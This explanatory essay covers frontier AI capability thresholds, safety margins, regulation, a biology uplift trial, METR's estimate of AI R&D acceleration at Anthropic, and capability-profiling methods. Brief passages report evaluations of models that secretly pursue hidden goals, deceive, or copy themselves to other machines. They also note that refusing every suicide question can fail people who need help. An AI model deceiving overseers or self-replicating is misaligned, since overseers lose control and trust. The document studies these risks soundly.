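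Two tests with the same label can measure different things. None of the models Shanghai AI Lab tested crossed the yellow line in its "uncontrolled AI R&D" category, but that test looked for models that appear to follow their developers' goal while secretly pursuing another. Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns how fast AI is improving, so a good result on the Shanghai test would not be evidence about that threshold. Shanghai AI Lab's tests of hazardous biological and chemical knowledge also measure both what a model knows and how often it refuses to share it. A developer assessing capability has to separate the two, because an attacker may find a way around the refusals.

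The developer should act at a score lower than the one it thinks is dangerous. The difference between the two scores is the safety margin. Suppose experts believe that a model scoring 80% on a troubleshooting test could give novices dangerous help. The testers think that better prompts and tools might add 10 points to the score, that the model may gain 8 points before they test it again, and that the measurement could be 4 points too low. To allow for all three at once, the developer should act at 58%.

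Google DeepMind calls such a score an "alert threshold" in its framework. It is meant to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. The Shanghai yellow lines serve a similar purpose, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that several companies use tiers so that protective measures begin well before the risk becomes intolerable.

A wider margin catches more dangerous models but also more harmless ones. In the earlier example, needless safeguards lose 10, and missing a dangerous model loses 990 more than catching it. The developer should therefore keep lowering the trigger as long as each extra dangerous model caught comes with fewer than 99 extra harmless ones. A developer who thought safeguards lose 20 would stop at about 49. The right margin therefore depends on the same judgement about acceptable risk as the threshold, and can't be worked out from the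 accuracy of the tests alone.

No margin is large enough to fix a *saturated test*. Models score so high on such a test that it no longer separates safe from dangerous capability levels, as happened when Astra was tested on ExploitBench.

A company can publish a threshold without publishing the test for it. In 2023 Anthropic promised that by the time its models reached one level of its safety policy, it would have defined the next, including "warning sign evaluations" for it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under the policy's third level of protection, when the policy had only general capability thresholds for the fourth and no detailed warning tests. Anthropic said that it had ruled out the need for the fourth level, and that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 promise. Outsiders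 could learn from the thresholds what worried the company, but the thresholds were much less useful for checking its claim that Claude Opus 4 fell below them.

### Attaching a response

The Shanghai scheme links risk levels to responses most clearly. A model in the green zone can go into ordinary use with continuous monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger protection and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

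Shanghai AI Lab applied these zones to 18 models, from small open ones by Alibaba and Meta to Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini. None reached the red zone. Most were yellow for persuasion and manipulation, and some models designed for long reasoning were yellow for deception or for copying themselves to other machines. No model crossed the yellow line for hacking. All of these models are now old, and the hacking result in particular is not evidence about Astra. The laboratory was also testing other developers' models, most of which it had no power to restrict, and no model was withdrawn because of a yellow rating for persuasion.

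OpenAI's two levels differ mainly in when the duty begins, which is before deployment for High and during development for Critical. When a model reaches Google DeepMind's alert threshold, the company first assesses how close the model is to the critical level and then prepares a response plan. That order makes sense because the threshold has a margin built in, so a model that has just passed it may still be well short of danger. The Frontier Model Forum similarly recommends using the shared biology threshold mainly to decide on further assessment or stronger safeguards, because a novice with excellent instructions still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials.

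Anthropic's current responses are looser, as the last section described for AI research. The company lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. In his review of version 3.0, Mowshowitz argued that if the second list describes what safety requires, doing anything less is insufficient by Anthropic's own standard. Anthropic would answer that some measures only work if its competitors adopt them too. That is plausible for a pause but less so for security against theft, which protects a company's model whatever its rivals do.

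### What the law asks developers to specify

The European Union and California have both made thresholds part of their rules for frontier AI. Developers can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must also apply a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation and other errors in their assessment.

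The code therefore follows the procedure above quite closely, but it leaves most of the specifics to the developer, who chooses where each tier begins, which tests to use, how wide to make the margin and how much risk to accept. The developer has to explain those choices to the regulator, the EU's AI Office.

California's Senate Bill 53 specifies more about the harm and less about how to set thresholds. It covers the number of deaths, the cost of the damage and the kinds of event that count, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or a model escaping its developer's control. A large developer must publish how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The thresholds may have several tiers, but the law doesn't require them to be measurable, any of them to be beyond the current model's capabilities, or the developer to leave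 a margin.

The California legislature made one of the political judgements itself when it decided how bad an outcome has to be to count. The statute covers a "foreseeable and material" risk but gives no figure for how likely the outcome may be. A company with a vague threshold can therefore obey the law, as long as it publishes the threshold and follows it.

### Biology: knowledge tests and a laboratory trial

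In the spring and summer of 2025, written tests suggested that the best models were close to or past the shared biology threshold. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under its third level of protection after evaluators found that it might help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete quoted Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, as saying of someone trying to make a dangerous virus that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". In July, after testing models on their knowledge of hazardous agents and their ability to find errors in laboratory protocols, Shanghai AI Lab could not rule out that most of them belonged in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. It said that any stronger claim would need more detailed study.

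The laboratory trial described in the first section tested models of the same generation. Hong and colleagues, who reported it in February 2026, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. With groups of roughly equal size, that is about four people compared with five.

The two kinds of evidence are compatible because they concern different steps. A written test shows whether the model has the knowledge. If a model fails such a test despite good elicitation, it probably can't guide a novice through the work, so a low score is useful evidence that the model is below the threshold. A high score is much weaker evidence that the model is above it, because the novice still has to keep cells alive, notice contamination and ask the right question when something goes wrong, and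 knowledge may not be what the novice lacks.

The trial comes closer to the wording of the threshold, since it measured novices and compared them with people who had no AI. Its results count against the idea that mid-2025 models had made this kind of laboratory work easy. But so few people in either group succeeded that a standard uncertainty range includes both a near-tripling of the success rate with AI and a cut of more than three-quarters. Most people would call a tripling "significant", so the trial could not establish that the models fell below Anthropic's or OpenAI's threshold, although it did make a large effect less likely.

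The trial's conditions differed from the thresholds in other ways. Anthropic's threshold allowed the attacker funding and up to a year, more than a trial like this can offer. Anthropic's baseline was the online resources available in 2023 and OpenAI's was the tools available in 2021, but the trial participants without AI worked in 2025. A real attacker could also practise, recruit a friend with laboratory experience, or be more determined than a volunteer.

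Anthropic's decision to apply the stronger safeguards in May 2025 still looks reasonable in light of the trial. On the figures in the earlier example, a 1% chance of danger was enough to justify them, and even someone who had seen the trial could reasonably have put the chance higher. The company also had to decide about nine months before the results appeared. By February 2026 it had released Claude Opus 4.6, to which the trial did not apply. A written test takes much less time to run than a trial with people in a laboratory, so developers will usually have only the weaker evidence from written tests when they decide. The trial is more useful for judging how much concern a high score on a written test warrants.

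### AI research: has progress doubled?

Anthropic's AI research threshold is unusual because it depends partly on what is happening inside the company, as well as on a model's test results. Zinner describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is the doubled pace of progress from the last section, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and that continuing the trend seems likely to bring still greater acceleration.

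OpenAI's framework sets two similar conditions for its Critical level in AI self-improvement, but they are much harder to meet. One is a superhuman AI research scientist. The other is a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If both companies doubled their old pace, Anthropic would meet its own threshold, but OpenAI would still be far from its Critical level.

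Anthropic's April clarification distinguished progress in capabilities from researchers' productivity, and the gap between them can be large. Suppose progress depends equally on research effort and computing power, growing with the square root of each. If researchers become twice as productive while computing power grows as before, progress speeds up by only about 41%. They would have to become four times as productive to double the rate of progress. In October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Under this simple assumption, progress would have become about three and a half times as fast, but no direct measurement has come close to that. METR treated the estimates as very weak evidence because staff gave them quickly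 in informal Slack polls (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)).

Anthropic had already relied on a staff survey in its February risk report. METR (2026) reviewed that report in May and found that its evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. The survey was small, its questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. The report also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it replaced the researchers. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this partly on its own tests and on what had happened since the model's release.

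In September, Anthropic published a different measure, the R&D Automation Index, which grades work from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with AI working entirely by itself. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's measured AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction under human oversight. The index measures who does the work, so a company could hand over a quarter of its tasks to AI and progress no faster if those tasks weren't limiting its pace.

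In September, the company still judged that it had not met the doubling threshold. According to Mowshowitz, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical report published with the model) put the acceleration at a factor of 1.5 or more. A later card, for Claude Haiku 5.5, put it at about 1.7.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on models, computing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Its main measurement compared how fast scores had risen before and since October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from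 many tests on one scale.

| What was measured | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's acceleration, public August report | Below 2 | Zinner |
| METR's calculation from the private version of that report | 1.97 | Zinner |
| Share of AI research work that Claude leads, August | 26% | Business Today |
| Acceleration in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 | Mowshowitz |
| METR's estimate, including newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Mowshowitz |
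| METR's estimate under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | Bot Mutiny |
| METR's estimate when it includes all developers' models | 1.4 | Bot Mutiny |

Anthropic's Automation Index and METR's estimate measure different things, so they do not conflict. The acceleration figures do measure roughly the same quantity, but at different dates and from different models. Much of the gap between 1.7 and 1.9 is because METR used newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. A developer that judged its progress only by the models it sells would have missed part of the acceleration.

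METR's baseline also differs from the one in Anthropic's policy. METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The policy compares the current pace with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow (Infobae). If the proper baseline were 20% faster, an acceleration of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. But if AI was already speeding up research in 2024 and 2025, the pace without it was slower than METR's baseline, and the true acceleration would be higher.

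METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Taking 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives a pace of about 1.7 from AI alone. That is less than double, but the policy requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The policy also requires that the acceleration be likely to continue. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times and it was not confident in the result.

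The lower estimate of 1.4 deserves some weight. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The index also covers well-specified tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress on messier work could be slower. The evidence makes it likely that Anthropic had sped up a good deal, but doesn't settle whether the speedup had reached exactly two.

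Outsiders can't examine the best of that evidence. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other developers speed up as well. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report within weeks on how the company measured up to its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

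Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The day before, it had written in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a model and the other is about where the company expects its research to go. But this means that the threshold now describes the company as a whole and no longer separates models that Anthropic may release from those it may not. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 when the threshold was about to be met.

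At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it had used the training delay to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic had also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Amodei presented the training delay as a voluntary effort to meet a higher standard of safety, and did not say that the threshold required it. Training is now due to start in January, but Anthropic says it will wait longer if its protections still fall short, which it will decide by its own judgement rather than by a score.

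## The case for a fuller account of what a model can do

Thresholds rely on proxy tasks, so someone has to judge how far the results apply to untested tasks. Supporters of *full characterisation* think this judgement involves too much guesswork and want an account of the model good enough to predict how it would perform on them.

An average score is a poor basis for such predictions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a model that averaged 79.8% on problems from an American mathematics competition. Anyone who knows only the average has to predict the same chance of success on the easiest problem as on the hardest. The average also depends on the mix of questions. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 62% on one set of science questions, and Zhou and colleagues point out that copying the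 hardest ones 500 times would push its score below 40%, although its ability in science would not have changed.

Information beyond a model's test score is valuable when it can change a decision. Suppose a model scores just below the threshold for action on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. If it lost marks because it lacked facts that an attacker could find in a textbook, it may be more dangerous than the score suggests. If it had the facts but couldn't work out which of them mattered, the same score is more reassuring. The developer might add safeguards in the first case but not in the second.

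### Why nobody can test everything

Full characterisation can't mean a list of everything a model can do. Suppose testers choose 1,000 tasks and test the model on each with every combination of ten tools, such as a web browser or a code editor. Each tool can be on or off, which gives 1,024 combinations. Adding five styles of prompt, four time limits and three levels of user skill brings the total to about 61 million cases. At 10 cents a run, trying each once would cost about $6 million, which a large company could afford. Ten more tools would raise the total to about 63 billion cases and the cost to $6.3 billion. Even then, the 1,000 tasks would be a tiny fraction of what people ask models to do.

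*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for models whose capabilities depend on context, prompting and tools. It adds that most organisations don't systematically list the ways somebody could misuse their systems.

The number of combinations matters less if their parts combine in a predictable way. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) examined coding agents, each made up of a language model and a "scaffold", the software that gives the model tools and organises its work. It found that an agent's ability is the sum of the model's ability and the scaffold's, with no need to adjust for particular pairings. For ten models and ten scaffolds, a tester would then estimate about 20 numbers instead of 100. But the finding is limited to coding, and the method does not yet work for models and scaffolds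 it has no data on. It also leaves out agents that use several language models together.

An engineer who knows the strength of a bridge and the weight of a lorry can predict whether the bridge will hold without driving the lorry across it. Zhou and colleagues try to make the same kind of prediction for AI models.

### Predicting success from a task's demands

The researchers first wrote rules for rating tasks on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, picking out relevant information and understanding what other people believe, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual a task is and how long a competent person would need for it, because a model may solve a familiar problem from memory or fail a long one by making many small mistakes. A separate figure accounts for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

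The ratings run from 0, for no demand, to "5+". Roughly one person in 1,000 should be able to meet a demand at level 4, and one in 10,000 a demand at level 5. On the knowledge scales, the levels roughly match stages of education from primary school to graduate study. The researchers derived this spacing from education statistics and extended it to the other scales as a rule of thumb, so a level is not a measured pass rate.

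GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then rated 16,108 questions on every scale. The questions came from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Five of the researchers also rated a sample by hand and discussed their larger disagreements to settle them. Agreement averaged 0.83 among the five before the discussion and 0.86 between their final ratings and GPT-4o's, on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. The five had helped develop the method, so outsiders might agree less. A person took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on a single scale, so one person would need roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours to rate the whole set on every scale. The method therefore depends on an AI rater.

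The researchers then place a model on the same scales. The model answers all the questions, and for each scale the researchers keep only the questions whose demand on that scale is at least as high as their demand on any other. They plot how often the model succeeds at each level and fit a curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should answer about half of the questions at that level, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5. Adding copies of the hard questions or releasing a better model would not change this figure.

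To predict how a model will do on a new task, someone rates the task's demands and compares them with the model's abilities. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because its second ability is two levels too low. Suppose the odds of success are even when that ability matches the demand, and change by a factor of four with each level above or below it. The model's odds are then 1 to 16, or a chance of about 6%. If further training raised its second ability to 4, the chance would be 50%, and at 5 it would be 80%.

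Zhou and colleagues train a separate statistical predictor for each model, using the demand ratings and the model's record of right and wrong answers. This takes about four seconds on a laptop processor. The most accurate alternative they tried, fine-tuning a language model to make the predictions, took 300 hours on a specialised chip.

### How accurate the predictions are

Their main measure of accuracy is AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. The averages in the table cover 15 models and give more weight to the more capable ones.

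| What the predictor had not seen | Demand ratings, average | Fine-tuned language model, average | Demand ratings, GPT-4o | Demand ratings, OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Entirely new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Entirely new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The demand ratings predict performance on familiar material little or no better than the alternative does, but they predict it better on new benchmarks. This supports the central claim of full characterisation, that an account of general abilities can help predict performance on tasks outside the tests.

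Unfortunately, the predictor loses the most accuracy on the strongest models, which matter most. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15, the predictor's score drops from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. At 0.71, given one question o1 gets right and one it gets wrong, the predictor puts them in the wrong order 29% of the time. Zhou and colleagues blame the shortage of very hard questions and the narrow range of benchmarks. Because o1 answered 84% of the whole set correctly, the predictor had relatively few failures to learn from. The researchers expect a harder and more varied set to help, and they propose extending the scales to level 10. That is plausible, but testers would have to keep finding harder questions as models improve, as they already do with ordinary tests.

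The predictions are more accurate about how often a model will succeed than about which questions it will get right. On new benchmarks, predicted success rates differed from actual rates by an average of about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned language model. A developer might therefore get a reasonable estimate of what share of a new set of tasks its model can do.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers published after the research appeared in *Nature*, claims that the method predicts the performance of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. The closest figures in the 2025 preprint are AUROC values of 0.88 and 0.87, but those are for familiar tasks. On new benchmarks, they fall to 0.83 and 0.82. AUROC is also a different measure from accuracy, which is the share of predictions that are correct. The figures for new benchmarks are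 a better guide to how much a release decision could rely on the method.

All 15 models are now old, and the questions were text with short answers that a computer could check. The results are therefore weak evidence about a model that works for hours with tools, as Astra does to find and exploit software flaws. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (October 2026) partly fills this gap. It gives each of 15 models one profile of its benchmark performance and another of what it does while carrying out tasks. The two profiles rank the models differently, but the first helps to predict the second. The predictions were more accurate than guessing the average for all seven kinds of operation, even for model families not used to build the predictor, though a safety decision needs more accuracy than that.

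Errors in these predictions may also be useful. If a model is worse at recovering from mistakes than its benchmark profile predicts, it may have an ability that its current tools and prompts fail to bring out. Testers could then try harder to elicit that ability, instead of taking the poor result as evidence that the model lacks it.

Dangerous tasks are also harder to rate. GPT-4o gave no usable rating for 0.9% of the questions, in some cases because OpenAI's moderation filters had flagged them. A developer rating the steps of a biological attack would probably have this problem far more often, and would need a rater without such filters.

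### Letting models search for capabilities

A profile describes a model only along the scales that somebody chose. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, propose a more open-ended search in which one AI model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject". The same model can play both parts. Each round of the search has five steps:

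1. The scientist receives a random sample of earlier tasks from an archive, which at first contains only trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
2. It writes a new family of tasks as a computer program, with instructions for the subject and a method of scoring. It checks its work for errors and adjusts the difficulty according to how easily the subject copes.
3. It compares the new tasks with the most similar ones in the archive and discards them if they aren't different enough to be interesting.
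4. The subject attempts the remaining tasks several times, reasoning step by step. The program marks answers where only one is correct, and GPT-4o judges the rest.
5. The archive stores the results, counting consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, including code, law, puzzles and creative writing. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers couldn't find online, but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in sequence. At about 10 cents per task created, the whole run would have cost a few hundred dollars at most, so cost is not a serious objection to such searches.

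Lu and colleagues checked the results with an online survey. Participants considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and they mostly agreed with the automatic scores, with an F1 score of 0.86 out of 1. The F1 score falls when a judge passes wrong answers or fails right ones. The automatic judge passed slightly too many answers. Agreement was lower on the tasks that participants found very difficult, which is a problem for safety testing because the most dangerous abilities are likely to involve hard tasks. Participants may also have misjudged some of those tasks.

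Two examples that the researchers chose to display are doubtful. In one "success", GPT-4o received three views of an object and described it as a pyramid. But on a natural reading, the front view makes the object seven units tall and the side view makes it five, so the task has no correct answer. In a "failure", GPT-4o had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each one and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" in place, but a computer program that followed the steps literally would have done the same. A safety team would need experts to check any important discovery by hand.

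The search also fell far short of covering everything GPT-4o could do. About 27% of proposals were new over the whole run, and about 20% were still new at the end. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist, the search found 2,873 new tasks for GPT-4o in 46 groups, including many unusual ones that combined different subjects. The results therefore depend heavily on which model is the scientist. If the search finds nothing alarming in biology, that could be because the scientist never proposed the right task. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists and using the method to supplement existing safety tests.

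They tested only single exchanges in text and report mostly harmless abilities, so their results are weak evidence about whether such a search would find a dangerous one. A more capable scientist might do better. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) uses a similar scientist to look for surprising capabilities and failures, and for tasks that distinguish models by level of expertise. As its title suggests, it also aims to find new expert models. Lu and colleagues likewise suggest that models might improve themselves by learning from the tasks they generate. A developer that searches for its model's weaknesses could therefore end up with a good training set for removing them, including those that currently make the model safer.

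Publishing the results carries risks too. Lu and colleagues released their code and records, which did little harm because the records contained riddles. Similar records for a model like Astra could include working attacks and the prompts that produced them. CSIS recommends that developers disclose enough about their methods and limitations for others to audit them, but withhold instructions that would help with misuse. A profile on general scales is much safer to publish, since an attacker gains little from learning that a model has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, but it is also much less useful for checking a claim about a particular weapon. A regulator or auditor could examine the full records in confidence, though the public would then have to trust their conclusions, as it does with METR's work at Anthropic.

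### The call for a science of evaluation

Zhou and colleagues argue that the science of evaluation has not kept up with general-purpose AI. They complain that benchmarks often don't measure what their names suggest. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also depends considerably on most of the other abilities they assess. Some tests of reasoning about time cover such a narrow range of difficulty that they can barely register improvement. Microsoft adds that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on a harder one. A developer's impression of the model would therefore depend heavily on which test it used to set a safety threshold.

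Anthropic made a similar criticism on 13 November 2026. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company as writing, "A safety claim is only as sound as the eval [evaluation] behind it." Results can change when testers switch from multiple-choice to open questions, or merely reorder the possible answers. Anthropic wants measurement specialists to design tests with experts in the relevant risk, and to report the statistical uncertainty and enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

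Anthropic was especially critical of tests that use a single prompt. In its example, reported by Business Standard, a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative, then gradually turns the conversation into a romance scam. Each question may look harmless by itself. Anthropic recommends that a second AI model play the user and respond to each answer, and that the tested model fail if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point. If a model has an independent 2% chance of giving a harmful reply each time, it will fail 2% of single-prompt tests but about 45% of conversations with 30 replies.

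Anthropic was writing mainly about how models behave towards users, so its criticism concerns their tendencies more than their capabilities. It also objected to using refusal rates as a measure of safety, because a model that refuses every question about suicide may score well while failing someone who needs help. Capability tests that allow only one prompt can also mislead, because a novice in a laboratory can tell the model what went wrong and ask again, and may get much more help that way than from the first answer. A fuller account would cover both what a model can do and what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which is about measuring tendencies, draws on Zhou and colleagues' set of rated questions.

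Anthropic's warnings about AI judges apply to both methods described above. According to Business Standard, such judges may prefer longer answers or accept a harmful one because it includes a warning. When Anthropic tested how well a model could judge proposals for safety research, the model agreed with experienced researchers only 60% of the time. Rating how much logic a question requires is probably easier, and Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with people's. But any developer that uses a newer judge, or applies an old one to more difficult material, should repeat that comparison.

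### From a profile to a decision

Even a perfect profile would not determine whether to release a model. A developer with 18 ability levels and a long list of tasks would still need a rule for using them to choose among its options. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) offers part of such a rule. It estimates how suitable a model is for a particular job by combining measurements of the model's abilities with experts' ratings of how important each ability is for that job. A safety team could ask biosecurity experts to rate the abilities needed for each step of an attack. But the experts would also have to say how much of each ability is dangerous. They might agree that picking out relevant information matters most when an experiment has failed, without knowing whether level 4 of that ability is enough to be dangerous.

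Supporters can reply that profiles can improve thresholds without replacing them. Suppose experts identify a laboratory problem that usually stops novices, and rate its demand for natural science at level 5. The developer decides to add safeguards once a model has a 50% chance of solving the problem. If each missing level again divides the odds by four, and no other demand lowers them, a model with an ability of 4.3 has about a 27% chance. A successor with an ability of 5.2 has about a 57% chance, so it needs the safeguards. The developer can conclude this without asking either model to solve the dangerous problem.

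A capability profile is probably most useful in a release decision for predicting how a model would perform on untested tasks, because testers can't safely run many of the tasks that concern them most. These predictions are also the hardest to get right, because the task is unfamiliar, the model is stronger than those researchers used to develop the method, and nobody can check the answer directly. A prediction that the model would perform well on a dangerous task is therefore a good reason to investigate further or add safeguards, but a prediction that it would perform poorly is a much weaker reason to release it without them.

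Zhou and colleagues also suggest using predictions after release to identify the kinds of request a model can handle reliably, and to reject others where failure would be harmful. This could prevent accidents, such as bad medical advice, but it would do little against misuse, where the danger comes from requests the model carries out successfully.

Delay is a stronger objection than the resources needed to produce the profile. Zhou and colleagues obtained nearly the same profiles from a much smaller set of questions, and *Scales++* (2025) uses their scales to choose small test sets that need less computing. But studies of people or of whole companies take much longer, as the biology trial and METR's work at Anthropic did. While a developer waits for the results, it loses revenue and defenders go without a useful tool. The account also goes out of date when somebody builds better tools for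 the model, and CSIS recommends new assessments after any material change in performance.

A developer could limit the delay by making a quick profile of every model and saving the slower studies for areas where the profile puts the model near a threshold. It would still have to study some other areas, chosen at random, to catch cases where the profile wrongly put the model far from a threshold.

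## The case for limits on general capability

Neither thresholds nor profiles cover a danger that nobody has thought to look for. Supporters of general limits therefore want developers to stop at an agreed level of some measure that improves with nearly every ability. A developer would not have to know which dangerous capability comes next, but it would need good reason to believe that dangerous capabilities grow as the measure improves. It would usually reach the limit during training, before it had a finished model to release.

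OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. It also proposed that an international authority inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power.

### Training compute

Legislators have mostly based their thresholds on *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. The laws impose extra duties on developers whose models exceed these thresholds, but none forbids developers to exceed them.

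Compute has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and the number of pieces of text in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion pieces of text would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than the European figure and about an eighth of the American one.

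But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Suppose better methods cut the amount needed by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after, and soon afterwards less than even the European threshold. The law would then exempt a model as dangerous as those it was meant to cover.

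This has already begun to happen with the American figure. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including models that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, in many cases far less. His colleague Jared Kaplan added that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ in a single training run. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been calling since June for a threshold of 10²⁵. On the assumption above, that threshold would restore the rule's original reach for about two years.

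A limit on all the compute that a company uses to improve AI would be harder to escape. Kaplan thinks compute may still be the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, artificial training data and later stages of training all require it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define what such a limit should count. Counting everything the company does would be simplest, but they would exempt some work so that companies can use the rest of their compute for safety and for giving outsiders access. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. Such a limit could slow a company down, but it would provide little evidence about whether a particular model is safe to release.

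### Pachocki's proposal

In an essay OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki proposed measuring what training achieves instead of the resources it uses. He wants developers to compare their models by log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. *Pretraining* is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time.

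At each point in a test text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and log-perplexity is the average error. If the model gave the right tokens probabilities of 90%, 50%, 25% and 80%, the errors would be 0.11, 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22 using natural logarithms, and the log-perplexity would be 0.60. Perplexity is the exponential of log-perplexity, as *Perplexity of a probability distribution* explains, so here it would be 1.83. The model would be about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 1.83 equally likely tokens.

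Pachocki matched OpenAI's scores to the abilities that appeared with them.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A run of solutions to open mathematical problems |
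| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | 50–51% | Unknown |

*The middle column assumes natural logarithms and gives the geometric mean.*

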